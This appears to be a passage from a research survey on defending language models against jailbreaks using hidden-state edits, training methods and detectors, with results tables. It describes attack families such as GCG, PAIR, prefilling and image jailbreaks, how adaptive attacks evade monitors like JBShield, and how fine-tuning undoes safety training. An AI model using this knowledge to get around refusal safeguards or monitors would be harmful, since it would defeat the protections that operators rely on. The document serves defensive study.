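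1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it by gradient descent, with the method that Wollschläger and colleagues developed for their work on refusal cones.
2. Add the direction to the list, and compute perpendicular unit vectors q₁ to q_k that span every direction on the list.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts while deleting this whole subspace at every layer and token:

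   h' = h − (h·q₁)q₁ − … − (h·q_k)q_k

4. In the same training steps, keep the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's, with nothing deleted.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number in its hidden state is large. In round one, the deletion sets that number to zero, so the model can refuse only by using something else, such as the second number. In round two, the deletion sets both numbers to zero, so the model needs a third way to refuse.

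Coalson and Hong run ten rounds, save the model after each one, and keep the version that best resists attacks on 50 separate requests. They choose it using five of the six attack types in the main test, but generate these attacks on the original model. The main results therefore only partly test resistance to unseen attacks. The main test is still demanding because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR search for new prompts against each defended model.

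| Model | Average success of six attacks | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

Average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning fell by less than one point on every model. The models also refused more harmless prompts. On XSTest, the average share they answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. Coalson and Hong's overall figure of 88.5% understates this effect because half of that score comes from everyday Alpaca instructions, which models rarely refuse. The training data also included 200 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal might be worse on harmless prompts of a different kind.

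Attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time across the five models, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 2.1% for latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the hidden states at each training step. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% could be due to chance, but latent adversarial training needs about five times as much computation per step and produced models that refused more harmless prompts.

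Coalson and Hong removed all ten new refusal directions from the trained Llama 3 model to test whether the directions were independent. The model then answered 1% of the harmful requests, up from none. They also trained a version by deleting only the newest direction in each round. Removing all ten directions from that version made it answer 97%.

This is good evidence that deleting the whole subspace matters, but weaker evidence that the ten directions act as ten backups. A model that still refuses without any of them must be using something else, and directions six to ten were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce non-linear mechanisms, which their search can't find. Refusal also still depends partly on a single direction. When they found and removed a new refusal direction in the finished Llama 3 model, the model answered 17% of harmful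 requests, compared with 93% for the original model.

The method doesn't reliably stop prefilling. It reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefilling still worked on Llama 3 at least 83.5% of the time. DeepRefusal did much better on that model in Xie and colleagues' tests, probably because it trains on answers that already begin with harmful text.

### Raising harmfulness and refusal together

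Some jailbreaks activate a model's harmfulness direction without activating its refusal direction, or the reverse. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (harmfulness and refusal coupling) to make the two rise together. Let c_h be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction. Let c_r be the similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the last template token. The losses are

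for a harmful prompt: max(0, m − c_h) + max(0, m − c_r)

for a harmless prompt: max(0, c_h) + max(0, c_r)

where m is a target that the engineer sets. If m is 0.3 and a harmful prompt has c_h = 0.4 and c_r = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.2, so training raises the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the response, in case the harm becomes clear only there. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its usual predictions on harmless ones.

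The loss has a separate term to raise each signal on harmful prompts, but no term links the two, despite the name. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect, and they recompute the directions every 200 steps. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the targeted layers.

| Model | PAIR | Persuasive rewriting | DeepInception | CodeAttack | XSTest prompts refused |
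|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 6% | 66% → 1% | 25% → 1% | 35% → 29% | 11% → 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 14% | 73% → 4% | 64% → 1% | 42% → 34% | 9% → 3% |

Average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed. The results also held up in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the success rates of PAIR, persuasion and DeepInception fell below 1% and CodeAttack's fell from 69% to 24%.

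On Llama 3.1 8B, a standard form of preference training called DPO lowered the average attack success rate to 6.7%, compared with 9.2% for HARC, but the DPO model refused 49% of the XSTest prompts. HARC stops most attacks without increasing over-refusal much, if at all. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did worse than HARC on both measures, with 15.7% of attacks succeeding and 24% of XSTest prompts refused. Some of that difference may come from HARC's training term for preserving the model's usual predictions, which the ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

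The poor results on CodeAttack may have arisen because the model trained on plain harmful requests, and what it learned didn't carry over to requests disguised as code. This is more likely than Chua and colleagues' explanation, which is that CodeAttack's hidden states are nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the loss has almost nothing to amplify. Under the paper's formula, the cosine for a hidden state of a given length changes fastest when the state is perpendicular to the direction, so the loss would have the largest gradient on these prompts if they were in the training data.

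### Training compared with edits at run time

Chua and colleagues compared HARC directly with conditional steering (CAST). On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 36% of the time with CAST and 9% with HARC, and CAST refused 28% of the XSTest prompts. CAST did better when Sheng and colleagues tested it on the same model, so its results must depend heavily on its settings or the choice of attacks. AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own run-time method, performed nearly as well as HARC, although it was tested against different attacks.

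Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a monitor, a small neural network trained on the circuit breaker data. It checks the hidden state of every token in a response and stops the response if it detects harm. At about the same rate of false alarms, attacks on Mistral succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time with the monitor and 11.2% with circuit breakers over five test settings. On Llama 3, the averages were 6.8% and 3.1%. Monitoring the hidden states gave much of the benefit without changing the weights, although these attacks weren't designed to fool the monitor.

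Computing time is unlikely to determine the choice between the two approaches. Training circuit breakers took 20 minutes on one GPU and training DeepRefusal took about 45, and neither slows the finished model down. Coalson and Hong's loop takes longer because it has ten rounds, but most of the benefit came within the first five to seven. AlphaSteer is quicker to fit than any of these but adds a little computation to every request.

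Run-time edits are easier to adjust than changes to the weights. An operator can weaken steering for a trusted customer, such as a security company, or switch it off as soon as a problem appears. Changing the weights affects every user, including those whose prompts a conditional edit would have left alone. An operator who wants both the original and the changed behaviour has to keep two versions of the model. LoRA makes this easier, because the operator can store the added matrices separately and load them only when needed.

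If a developer publishes a model's weights, protection added by training comes with them, whereas anyone who downloads the model can leave out a run-time edit. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training also make it harder to disable refusal by removing a direction. But someone with the weights can train the model further, and Chua and colleagues found that training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC. They think methods that change the hidden states more broadly would be harder to undo, because HARC changes only a small subspace. Training also can't protect a model whose original version is already public, as it is for all the models in these tests, because an attacker can download that version.

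## Do edits built from known attacks stop unseen ones?

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so an operator's calibration set will always lack some of the attacks that reach the model. The evidence on whether defences transfer to these unseen attacks is mixed. In one experiment, editing with a direction derived from a single jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. In other experiments, detectors and conditional edits did badly on attacks they weren't built from.

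### One jailbreak's direction against the others

Ball and colleagues ran the most encouraging experiment. They started with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and kept the 12 to 14 types that worked well enough on each of four chat models. For each type, they averaged the change that the jailbreak caused in a middle layer's hidden state at the end of the instruction. They scaled the resulting vectors to the same length, then subtracted each one at every token while the model answered 20 successful jailbreak prompts of every type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector.

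Average attack success fell from 100% to at most 14%, but stayed at 57% or higher with random vectors. These averages include the attack type each vector came from, but excluding it raises the highest average only to 15%. In Qwen 1.5 14B, no attack succeeded in 142 of the 144 combinations of vector and attack. On the three models where GCG worked well enough to give a vector, that vector stopped almost all attacks, even though GCG suffixes are gibberish and the other jailbreaks are mostly ordinary prose. The worst single result was in MPT 7B, where 55% of the attacks that impose odd style rules still worked against a vector from prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article.

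The vectors mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. But some similarity is expected because every vector starts from the same point, the average hidden state for plain harmful requests. If this point and the averages for two types of jailbreak were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the two vectors would be 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. The measured similarities therefore show that jailbreaks move hidden states away from the average for plain harmful requests, but not that they move them to the same region.

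For an edit to transfer to an unseen attack, the attack may only need to move the hidden state away from those of plain harmful requests. The earlier role-play example can show this if we add a third number to the hidden state, for gibberish.

| Prompt | Hidden state | After subtracting the role-play vector (−6, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (8, 0, 0) | – |
| Role-play jailbreak | (2, 5, 0) | (8, 0, 0) |
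| Gibberish jailbreak | (2, 0, 5) | (8, −5, 5) |
| Harmless request | (0, 0, 0) | (6, −5, 0) |

Subtracting the role-play vector fully restores the refusal signal for the gibberish jailbreak, although it leaves the gibberish unchanged. The vectors for the two jailbreaks have a cosine similarity of 0.59, within the range that Ball and colleagues measured. However, the same subtraction also gives the harmless request three-quarters of a harmful request's refusal signal.

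A vector can evidently help stop jailbreaks even when it comes from a change that rarely causes them. Translating a request into Italian worked as a jailbreak only 4% of the time on Vicuna 13B, but subtracting the Italian vector cut the average success of the other jailbreaks to 36% on that model, 15% on Vicuna 7B and 4% on Qwen.

Ball and colleagues never tested the jailbreak vectors on harmless prompts. When they added a separate harmfulness vector to harmless questions, Vicuna 13B refused to name online communities for gardeners. When they subtracted a jailbreak vector, some answers became repetitive. Their experiment is good evidence that the jailbreak vectors transfer, but it can't show whether an operator could use them without making the model refuse ordinary requests.

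### Detecting an attack that is missing from the training data

JBShield subtracts its jailbreak direction only from prompts that its detector flags, so transfer depends on the detector as well as the direction. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability a when there is no defence, the detector catches a share r of attack prompts, and the edit stops a share e of those it is applied to. If detection is unrelated to whether the attack would have worked, then

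remaining success rate = a(1 − r·e)

If an attack succeeds 60% of the time without the defense, and the edit stops 95% of the otherwise successful attacks it is applied to, a detector that catches 95% of the attack prompts lowers the success rate to about 6%. With a detector that catches only 11%, the success rate is still about 54%, and even a perfect edit would lower it only to about 53%.

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield's transfer only for detection and on one model, where F1 was below 0.2 for Puzzler. If the test set has equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and the detector raises few false alarms, an F1 of 0.2 means it catches about 11% of the jailbreaks. JBShield's much higher scores in the main tests came from calibrating it separately for each attack.

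Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict from the last token's hidden state whether each attack would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could learn curved boundaries.

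When the training and test sets contained the same attack types, the probes trained by Kirch and colleagues were more than 80% accurate on three models and about 70% or more on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine at a time, and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Non-linear probes had the same problem. Only the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, gave consistently better results.

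Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. Another explanation is that the probes partly learned which types of attack tend to succeed. If role-play usually works on a model and misspelling usually doesn't, a probe can score well by recognising role-play, but this won't help it predict which prompts of a new type will succeed. The probes also had few successful attacks to learn from on the four safer models, where the median attack succeeded 2% to 10% of the time, compared with 26% on Mistral.

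Telling successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones is also harder than what a defence has to do. An operator wants to flag every harmful prompt, including those the model would have refused anyway. A detector could fail to distinguish the two kinds of jailbreak and still separate both from harmless prompts. The result is therefore strong evidence against a simple, universal signal of jailbreak success, but weaker evidence against a universal signal of harm.

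### AlphaSteer with attacks left out

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested on unseen attacks AlphaSteer, a complete conditional edit that grows with a linear harmfulness score. They fitted it to Mistral 7B using jailbreaks from one, two, three and then all six attacks. The attacks included GPTFuzz (which alters hand-written templates), TAP (a close relative of PAIR) and a few-shot attack that works from examples. The table gives average StrongREJECT harmfulness scores, not success rates.

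| Attacks used to fit AlphaSteer | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63% | 75% | 51% | 63% | 65% | 41% |
| GCG | 9% | 36% | 27% | 38% | 41% | 19% |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8% | 2% | 24% | 37% | 38% | 17% |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8% | 2% | 4% | 36% | 37% | 16% |
| All six | 8% | 2% | 3% | 8% | 7% | 7% |

When the training set contained only GCG, the average score for the five unseen attacks was 32%. That was much worse than the 9% for GCG itself but well below their 59% average with no defence, so some of the protection transferred. Adding AutoDAN nearly eliminated harmful answers to AutoDAN prompts but lowered every other score by less than three points. PAIR stayed at 36% or above until the training set included it. Chen and colleagues added PAIR, TAP and the few-shot attack in one step, so the table can't show whether training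 on PAIR would have been enough to stop TAP.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sheng and colleagues, who tested AlphaSteer only on unseen attacks and found average attack success rates of 7% or less on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Mistral may be harder to defend. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the undefended Mistral model had an average harmfulness score of 60%, compared with 15% for Llama 3 8B, so jailbreaks may remove more of the signal that AlphaSteer's score relies on. The setup may also matter, since Chen and colleagues had to adapt AlphaSteer and were arguing for a rival method. They ran the hold-out test only on Mistral, so it is too early to say that AlphaSteer generally fails on unseen attacks.

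### Does transfer cost over-refusal?

The results may conflict because the studies measure different kinds of edit, though none of them tests this directly. Ball and colleagues applied their edit to every prompt, so it didn't depend on detecting an attack. JBShield and AlphaSteer vary the edit with the prompt, so an attack that their score misses gets little or no edit. An operator could lower JBShield's thresholds to catch more unseen attacks, but would also catch more harmless prompts. With low enough thresholds, the method would edit every prompt. If this explanation is right, any of these defences could be made to work on unseen attacks, but the model would also refuse more harmless prompts.

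Sheng and colleagues' refusal vector, applied to every prompt, stopped every attack on Llama 3.1 8B but made the model refuse nearly all the XSTest prompts. Kirch and colleagues found their probes more useful for editing than for prediction. When they shifted the hidden states of plain harmful requests to lower a probe's estimate of jailbreak success, the models complied less often. The effect was clearest with the probes that were small neural networks, although these had trouble predicting whether unseen attacks would succeed. They applied the edit to every token of every prompt and checked its side effects on MMLU, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

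*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on the same attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the three defences, only CAST makes its edit conditional. All three normally take their directions from plain harmful and harmless prompts, so these attacks would be unseen.

| Method | AIM | GCG | Cipher | Translation | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
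| No defence | 43% | 40% | 100% | 78% | 7% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 8% | 6% | 39% | 56% | 13% |
| Surgical | 0% | 12% | 90% | 18% | 26% |
| CAST | 0% | 34% | 100% | 54% | 6% |

CAST caused the least over-refusal and let through the most attacks, which fits the explanation. But editing every prompt doesn't guarantee transfer to unseen attacks, because Surgical hardly affected the cipher attack. On Gemma 2 9B, Jailbreak Antidote raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 17% to 22%, but AIM, cipher and translation attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time. The edit also has to be strong enough and in a direction that affects the attack.

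AlphaSteer is the main evidence against the explanation, because its edit depends on the prompt, yet in Sheng and colleagues' tests it did well at both stopping attacks and leaving harmless prompts answered. This makes sense if its score responds to the harmful request rather than to the jailbreak text around it. An unseen jailbreak that leaves the request recognisable would then score high too, and the trade-off would be severe only for attacks that hide the harm, such as CodeAttack. Applying Ball and colleagues' vectors to XSTest, first on every prompt and then only on flagged ones, would test the explanation directly. If it is right, editing every prompt should stop more unseen attacks but also make the model refuse many more harmless prompts.

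### Simulating attacks that nobody has collected

Chen and colleagues try to avoid the shortage of attack data by generating hidden states that resemble those of successful jailbreaks. They start from harmful requests that the model refuses. At an early layer, they add a vector v to the hidden state and measure how much this changes a later layer:

change = (later hidden state with v) − (later hidden state without v)

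The method searches for many vectors at once, favouring those that cause a large change in a consistent direction for all prompts. A penalty keeps the vectors close to perpendicular so that they do different things. The search uses no jailbreak prompts, yet many of the resulting vectors make the model comply with harmful requests. On average, 62 of the 128 vectors produced a harmful answer to each request on Llama 3 8B, 75 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 94 on Mistral 7B.

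The defence itself is a small neural network f that gives each hidden state a score, with higher scores for states in which the model refuses. At run time, the edit moves the hidden state uphill in several small steps:

h' = h + η∇f(h)

Here η is the step size. Since the gradient ∇f depends on the hidden state, two jailbreaks can get different edits. Where f is flat, the gradient is zero and the hidden state does not change.

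Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the vectors to find simulated jailbreak states where f is nearly flat, which are the ones the current defence would fail to move. The second adjusts f with three aims:

- Refusal states should score higher than all others, with a limit on how steep f can be.
- The gradient should be close to zero at the hidden states of harmless prompts.
- The gradient should be large at the simulated jailbreak states.

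Suppose a hidden state is a single number, with harmless prompts near 0 and refusals near 10. At first, f is flat up to 5 and then rises with a slope of 1. A jailbreak at 6 reaches 10 in four steps of size 1, but a jailbreak at 3 doesn't move because f is flat there. If the first training step generates a state at 3, the second makes f slope upwards there too. But if an attack puts the hidden state at 0, no choice of f can move it without also moving the harmless prompts.

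Chen and colleagues trained the defence on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, half of them chosen because they look dangerous. The table shows the average harmfulness score over the same six attacks and the share of harmless but dangerous-looking OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

| Model | No defence | AlphaSteer | Simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9%, 7.4% | 5.4%, 24.4% | 4.0%, 16.6% |
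| Mistral 7B | 59.7%, 1.7% | 5.9%, 25.6% | 5.3%, 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3%, 4.6% | 4.5%, 25.5% | 4.5%, 23.3% |

On Mistral, the AlphaSteer figures are for the version fitted to all six attacks. Training on simulated states, without examples of any of these attacks, therefore gave about the same protection as training on real examples of all six. The abstract's claim that scores were "mostly below 5%" is true of 10 of the 18 combinations of model and attack.

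The defence greatly increased over-refusal. Mistral refused 21% of the OR-Bench prompts with it and 2% without it. The 21% may understate the problem, because 500 of the harmless training prompts also came from OR-Bench. Circuit breakers did much worse, refusing 36% to 83% of prompts on the same test. Scores for reasoning, knowledge and maths fell by at most four points. If stopping unseen attacks does require some over-refusal, simulated attacks seem to reduce the amount but not eliminate it.

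To find out why the method works, Chen and colleagues measured how well the simulated states match real attacks. For each attack type, they applied PCA to real jailbreak hidden states and kept the ten main directions. A simulated state's coverage is the share of its squared length that lies in the space these directions span, similar to Sheng and colleagues' measure for harmless prompts. For example, if the real attacks spanned only the first two of three axes, a simulated state of (3, 0, 4) would have a coverage of 9/25, or 0.36. Chen and colleagues report the average coverage of the 20 simulated states that match each attack best. On Llama 3 8B, coverage of all six attacks rose during training, while harmful answers became rarer. When the simulated states all had to produce the same compliant opening, coverage rose for only some of the attacks and the finished defence was weaker. Without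 the search for states that the defence fails to move, coverage stayed low and protection improved slowly.

These comparisons make it plausible that variety in the simulated states helps. But coverage is a loose measure. It depends only on the subspace, so h and −h have the same coverage even if only one of them is near real jailbreaks. Choosing the best 20 also lets coverage rise while most of the simulated states resemble no real attack. Chen and colleagues describe coverage as an aid to interpretation, not a causal proof.

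### Defending without a target direction

Dang and colleagues avoid using directions. They used PCA to plot the hidden states of seven types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B in three dimensions. The attacks lay in different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. This suggests that one fixed direction may suit some attacks better than others, but they point out that the plots can't show whether a shared safety direction exists. In the earlier three-number example, the role-play and gibberish jailbreaks would also appear far apart on a plot, even though both had lost the same amount of refusal.

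Their method, TERM (target-free entropy-guided residual modulation), monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If an attention head gives shares p₁ to p_K of its attention to K tokens, its normalised entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM averages H over the heads in one layer, first near the end of the prompt and then repeatedly as the model writes. If attention during the answer stays more diffuse than it was for the prompt, a control signal C rises from 0 towards 1. The signal then rescales whatever the layer adds to recent tokens:

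new output = input + ω × (original output − input)

with ω = 1 − βC, limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose β is 3. When C is 0, ω is 1 and nothing changes. When C is one-third, ω is 0 and the layer adds nothing. When C is 0.5, ω is −0.5 and the layer subtracts half of what it would have added.

TERM cut the average success rate of the seven attacks from 62% to 3% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 59% to 2% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 70% to 11% on Gemma 2 9B. The cipher attack, which CAST and Surgical mostly failed to stop on Llama, succeeded 1% of the time against TERM. Over-refusal also fell, from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama, which suggests that an edit can transfer well without increasing over-refusal.

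Dang and colleagues chose the layer to monitor by how well attention entropy separates harmful requests from school maths problems, but the two differ in much more than harm. It is also unclear why diffuse attention should indicate a jailbreak. When they removed the comparison with the prompt, over-refusal on Llama rose to 78% while attack success stayed at about 6%. The rescaling can evidently make the model refuse most prompts, harmful or not, so the method relies heavily on this comparison to avoid refusing harmless ones.

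TERM's results were much less consistent on other models. On Qwen 3 8B, average attack success fell only from 33% to 32%, and an attack that nests the request inside another task still worked 86% of the time. On Gemma 3 4B, average attack success fell from 57% to 37%, but over-refusal rose from 9% to 12%. A defence that needs no examples of an attack may therefore work well against new attacks on one model but do little on another.

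### Transfer when the attack is an image

Edits transfer to unseen attacks more clearly in models that accept images. Adding even a blank image to a harmful question made LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, comply 28 percentage points more often on one dataset. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tried to undo this effect. They took 50 harmful prompts that the model answered and 50 that it refused, all with images. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the refused prompts from that of the answered ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a vector d that points from refusal to compliance.

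For each new prompt, their defence runs the model with and without the image and subtracts one hidden state from the other to get the image's effect, Δh. If the cosine similarity between Δh and d is above 0.2, the defence removes that part of the effect:

h' = h − (Δh·d)d

All 100 prompts came from HADES, a dataset with five categories of harm, including violence and privacy. Wei and colleagues then used the same direction on other datasets and attacks. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 categories and RedTeam2K covers 16, so these tests include kinds of harm that HADES lacks.

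| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | ShareGPT4V 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 85% → 12% | 72% → 2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81% → 12% | 73% → 5% |
| RedTeam2K | 50% → 22% | 39% → 9% |
| Images optimised to cause compliance | 76% → 11% | 58% → 3% |
| Shuffled text and images | 85% → 15% | 79% → 8% |
| Harm shown only in the image (HADES) | 67% → 35% | 67% → 9% |

On LLaVA, the defence worked as well on MM-SafetyBench as on HADES but less well on RedTeam2K. It was weakest when the text was harmless and only the image conveyed the harm. The optimised and shuffled attacks used requests from HADES, so they test transfer to new attacks but not to new subjects.

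Wei and colleagues also computed nine directions for LLaVA, one for each combination of three datasets and three kinds of image. Every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at the layer they examined. This is better evidence of a shared direction than the similarities between Ball and colleagues' vectors, because directions computed from different datasets don't share an average.

The defence, which is applied conditionally, had almost no effect on three tests of ordinary ability. LLaVA's scores on two didn't change, and its score on the third fell from 32.1 to 31.6. These tests contain ordinary questions about images, so they may miss over-refusal on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Still, the condition seems to separate successful jailbreaks from harmless prompts well. The cosine similarity was usually above 0.3 for the jailbreaks and below 0.1 for the harmless prompts.

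A likely reason for this success is that the defence can compare each prompt with a version that has no image. In most of these tests the text is plainly harmful, so the model would often refuse it without the image, and the comparison isolates what the image changed. The defence doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks, where there is no image to remove. To make the same comparison for a role-play prompt, an operator would first have to separate the request from the jailbreak wording.

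## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. Adaptive attacks, whose designers know about the defence, usually succeed more often. The increase varies widely between defences, and even between models with the same defence.

### Why a fixed test set overstates security

A fixed test set measures how often a defence fails on existing prompts. An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can keep trying, so even if the defence rarely fails, the chance of a successful attack grows with each attempt. An attacker who learns from each blocked prompt needs fewer attempts.

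*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page). None withstood strong adaptive attacks. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while fixed attacks succeeded in none.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen 3 4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

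Some detectors fail completely against adaptive attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 adaptive ones. The highest-scoring adaptive prompt reached −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught any of them.

### What different attackers can access

Tests of hidden-state defences usually assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and knows every detail of the defence. This assumption is partly artificial for edits made at run time, because anyone running their own copy of the model can leave the edit out. It is more realistic when an operator serves an open-weight model with a private defence, although the attacker can then study the model but not the operator's directions and thresholds.

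Customers of a commercial model see only its answers, but they can still adapt their attacks, as the attackers in the Qwen 3 comparison did without access to the model's internals. Keeping the weights private also doesn't protect a model from jailbreaks developed on other models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another more reliably when the two models had similar hidden states.

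The most demanding tests let the attacker change the input vectors directly, which nobody can do by typing a prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Schwinn and Geisler used this access in 2024 to break both published circuit-breaker models 100% of the time.

### Design lessons from JBShield

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield against adaptive versions of three attacks, using 50 prompts per attack on each of five models. They report average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%. However, the first attack succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna 7B and never on the other four models, which gives an average of 3.6%, not the reported 0.4%.

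*Revisiting JBShield* reports that a stronger adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded up to 53% of the time against the detector and 31% against the edit at the standard calibration size. At other sizes, the rates reached 64% and 38%. The paper attributes the weakness to JBShield's design, since recalibrating with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind didn't fix it.

JBShield flags a prompt only when both of its tests raise an alarm. This is a reasonable way to protect harmless role-play, but it makes the defence easier to evade, because a prompt gets through if either test misses it. If each test independently missed 10% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless prompts, requiring both alarms would cut false alarms to 1% but raise missed jailbreaks to 19%. Acting on either alarm would instead cut missed jailbreaks to 1% but raise false alarms to 19%.

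Each test also depends on a single direction at a single layer, so JBShield ignores most of what happens in the model. Finally, JBShield should apply the edit only to prompts that its detector flags. Derya and Sunar explain the drop from 53% to 31% by saying that the edit acts as a second line of defence, which is puzzling because the detector missed nearly all of the attack prompts.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

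Derya and Sunar propose a replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each of a prompt's last five tokens, it computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32. The resulting 15 numbers form the prompt's "fingerprint". This refusal direction has the opposite sign from the usual one, so harmless prompts mostly score above zero and harmful ones mostly score below.

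RTV compares the fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful calibration prompts, and flags a prompt that is unlike both groups. It therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks. To measure how unusual a fingerprint f is, it uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the group's average fingerprint, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If a fingerprint had only two numbers, the formula would become

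d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the distances of the two numbers from their averages, measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose the two numbers come from different layers. Harmless prompts average (0.3, 0.3) and harmful ones (−0.3, −0.3). In both groups, each number has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation is 0.6. A prompt at (0.5, 0.5) is two standard deviations above the harmless average on both numbers, so d² = (4 − 4.8 + 4)/0.64 = 5, and d is about 2.2. A prompt at (0.5, 0.1) is the same straight-line distance from the harmless average, but d² = (4 + 4.8 + 4)/0.64 = 20, and d is about 4.5. The second prompt is more unusual because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

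RTV's score is the smaller of the distances to the two groups. With a threshold of 3, it would treat four prompts like this:

| Fingerprint | Distance to harmless group | Distance to harmful group | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.2 | 8.9 | 2.2 | Passes |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | Flagged |
| (−0.4, −0.2) | 7.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Passes |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Flagged |

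The third prompt looks like a plain harmful request. RTV lets it through because the model's own safety training should make the model refuse it.

In the real detector, Σ contains 120 separate values, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts, so Derya and Sunar stabilise the estimate with a standard method called shrinkage. They set the threshold so that 5% of the calibration prompts exceed it.

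On the attack that had beaten JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 133 (81%) at 1%. But Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying the hidden states that this attack produces, so the result mainly shows that they fixed a known problem. The nine attacks from JBShield's original tests are a better test of how RTV handles attacks in general. The table shows the share of 50 prompts that each detector caught.

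| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| SAA | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

These results are strong for a detector that used no jailbreak examples, since JBShield had 30 examples of each attack. RTV did worst on PAIR, whose fluent prompts have fingerprints close to those of harmless prompts. The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 may partly reflect how unusual these prompts are. All the harmless test prompts were Alpaca instructions, so RTV might also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

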